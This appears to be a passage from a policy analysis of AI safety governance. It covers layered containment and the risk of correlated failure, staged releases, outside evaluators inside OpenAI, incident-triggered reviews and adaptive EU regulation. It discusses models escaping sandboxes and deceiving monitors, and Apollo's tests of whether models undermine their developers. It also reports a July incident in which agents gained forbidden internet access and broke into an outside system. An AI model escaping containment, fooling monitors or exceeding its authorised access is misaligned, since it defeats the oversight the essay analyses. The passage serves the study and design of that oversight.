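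Multiplying the failure rates of these three layers can understate the risk if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape during a run, a 5% chance that the sandbox fails if it tries, and a 20% chance that the monitor then misses the escape. The chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1%. But a model clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the sandbox and the monitor would each fail half the time against such a model, the chance rises to 2.5%, 25 times higher. A reviewer should therefore look hardest for reasons why several layers might fail together.

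OpenAI's blocking levels are also thresholds set in advance, but they apply to a model's behaviour instead of its ability. They are therefore better suited to incidents like the July break-in, which depended on the agents' behaviour as well as their ability. There is little evidence yet that the approach works. OpenAI says it now uses safety cases, but it does not appear to have published a complete one for a training run. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

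### Staged access

A developer can also release a model to a few people first and widen access as it learns more. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access to the world, OpenAI has to rely more on the model itself behaving well.

A staged release helps when checks are too slow, because a surprise affects fewer people. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. A trial of 1,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a trial of 30,000 sessions about a 95% chance. Immediate release to users who run a million sessions a day would produce about 100 dangerous events on the first day. A staged release can therefore reveal fairly common faults with tolerable harm, including faults that nobody had listed, but it will miss very rare ones.

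Staged release is less good at finding misuse. The vetted security researchers who first received Astra's advanced cyber functions are unlikely to behave like criminals, so a first month with few incidents is weak evidence of what criminals would do. A developer also can't go back a stage once people have downloaded a model's weights. The July break-in occurred at the first stage, before anyone outside OpenAI had access.

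The developer also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. If it decides case by case whether the evidence seems sufficient, commercial pressure can influence each decision. Holding back useful functions also disadvantages customers outside the chosen group, including small organisations that might need the model to defend themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence that never reaches regulators. The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 have separate tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training,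 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

Apollo Research will assess four claims, quoted by thezvi: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Together, these claims make up much of a safety case, and Apollo's job is to challenge it, a role Haddon-Cave found missing from the Nimrod's safety case.

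This addition is the one most directly relevant to incentives. It can also shorten the time between checks, since evaluators can see a model during training. It makes outdated tests less of a problem because evaluators can look at training data and internal records as well as scores. But evaluators depend on the company for access. Apollo is allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

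Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is too narrow. She told reporters that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

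Von Arx has identified the most important restriction. In the summer, OpenAI's staff saw signs of forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue. An evaluator who had the test results but not the staff's messages could easily have missed that decision. The arrangement's value will be hard to judge until the evaluators publish. OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. A legal right of access would protect an evaluator who delivered bad news, because the company could not end that access by declining to renew the contract. It would also require rules on trade secrets and more qualified people than a few small organisations can supply.

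### Reviews triggered by incidents

A fixed review date suits a technology that changes predictably. When something unexpected happens, the developer should review its limits at once. The Code already requires a new assessment after some serious incidents. A review prompted by an incident can address a danger that no tier covers, provided somebody notices the first small case and recognises what it means.

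The summer's incidents led both OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards, which is good evidence that incidents prompt revisions. There is less evidence that the companies would revise them without publicity. It would help if they committed in advance, for example, to stop similar tests after any unauthorised access to an outside system until an independent reviewer has examined the cause. Such reviews would be more reliable if developers kept records of their agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, as OpenAI suggests.

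An automatic pause after every incident would be unworkable. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Eighty separate two-week pauses would last more than three years. Automatic pauses would also give companies a strong reason to classify incidents as minor. A sensible rule would require a quick review first, and a pause only if a model got past a safeguard the company was relying on. Someone outside the project would decide whether that had happened.

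Incident reviews also come too late for the worst dangers. Nobody should wait for a first engineered epidemic before tightening the biology tier. The NIH's guidelines are a better model for such dangers, because the NIH imposed containment based on a plausible danger and collected evidence afterwards.

### Rules that regulators can change quickly

The NIH was able to relax its guidelines within a few years partly because they were conditions for funding rather than an act of Congress. The EU has tried something similar with its AI Act, which states general duties and leaves the detail to the Code. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the Code a mechanism for updating expectations without reopening the law.

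In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute and others warned that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not address general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on rules for them in December 2023, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, five years after the warning. Uuk takes the episode as proof that the EU can adapt, which is fair for the text of the law, but five years is far too long to wait for a change to a capability threshold.

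Drafting the Code took nine months. If ability doubled every four months, it would grow almost fivefold in that time. A regulator wanting to correct a single tier or name a new risk would need a shorter procedure, perhaps an interim rule that takes effect within weeks and expires unless the regulator confirms it after consultation. This would address outdated tests and gaps in the list of risks, and take the decision away from the company that benefits, though companies would still lobby.

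Changing thresholds quickly requires staff who know what to change. Uuk reports that the AI Office has more than 125 employees and that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to new dangers. That is a reasonable base, but some of those employees are lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Frequent changes would also force developers to keep rewriting their procedures, which would burden small developers most.

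A regulator that can tighten rules quickly can usually loosen them quickly too, and a government that wants its AI industry to catch up may use that power to loosen them. The NIH published its evidence and reasons when it relaxed its guidelines, so scientists who disagreed could challenge them. A regulator that can change an AI threshold in a few weeks should also have to publish its evidence and reasons.
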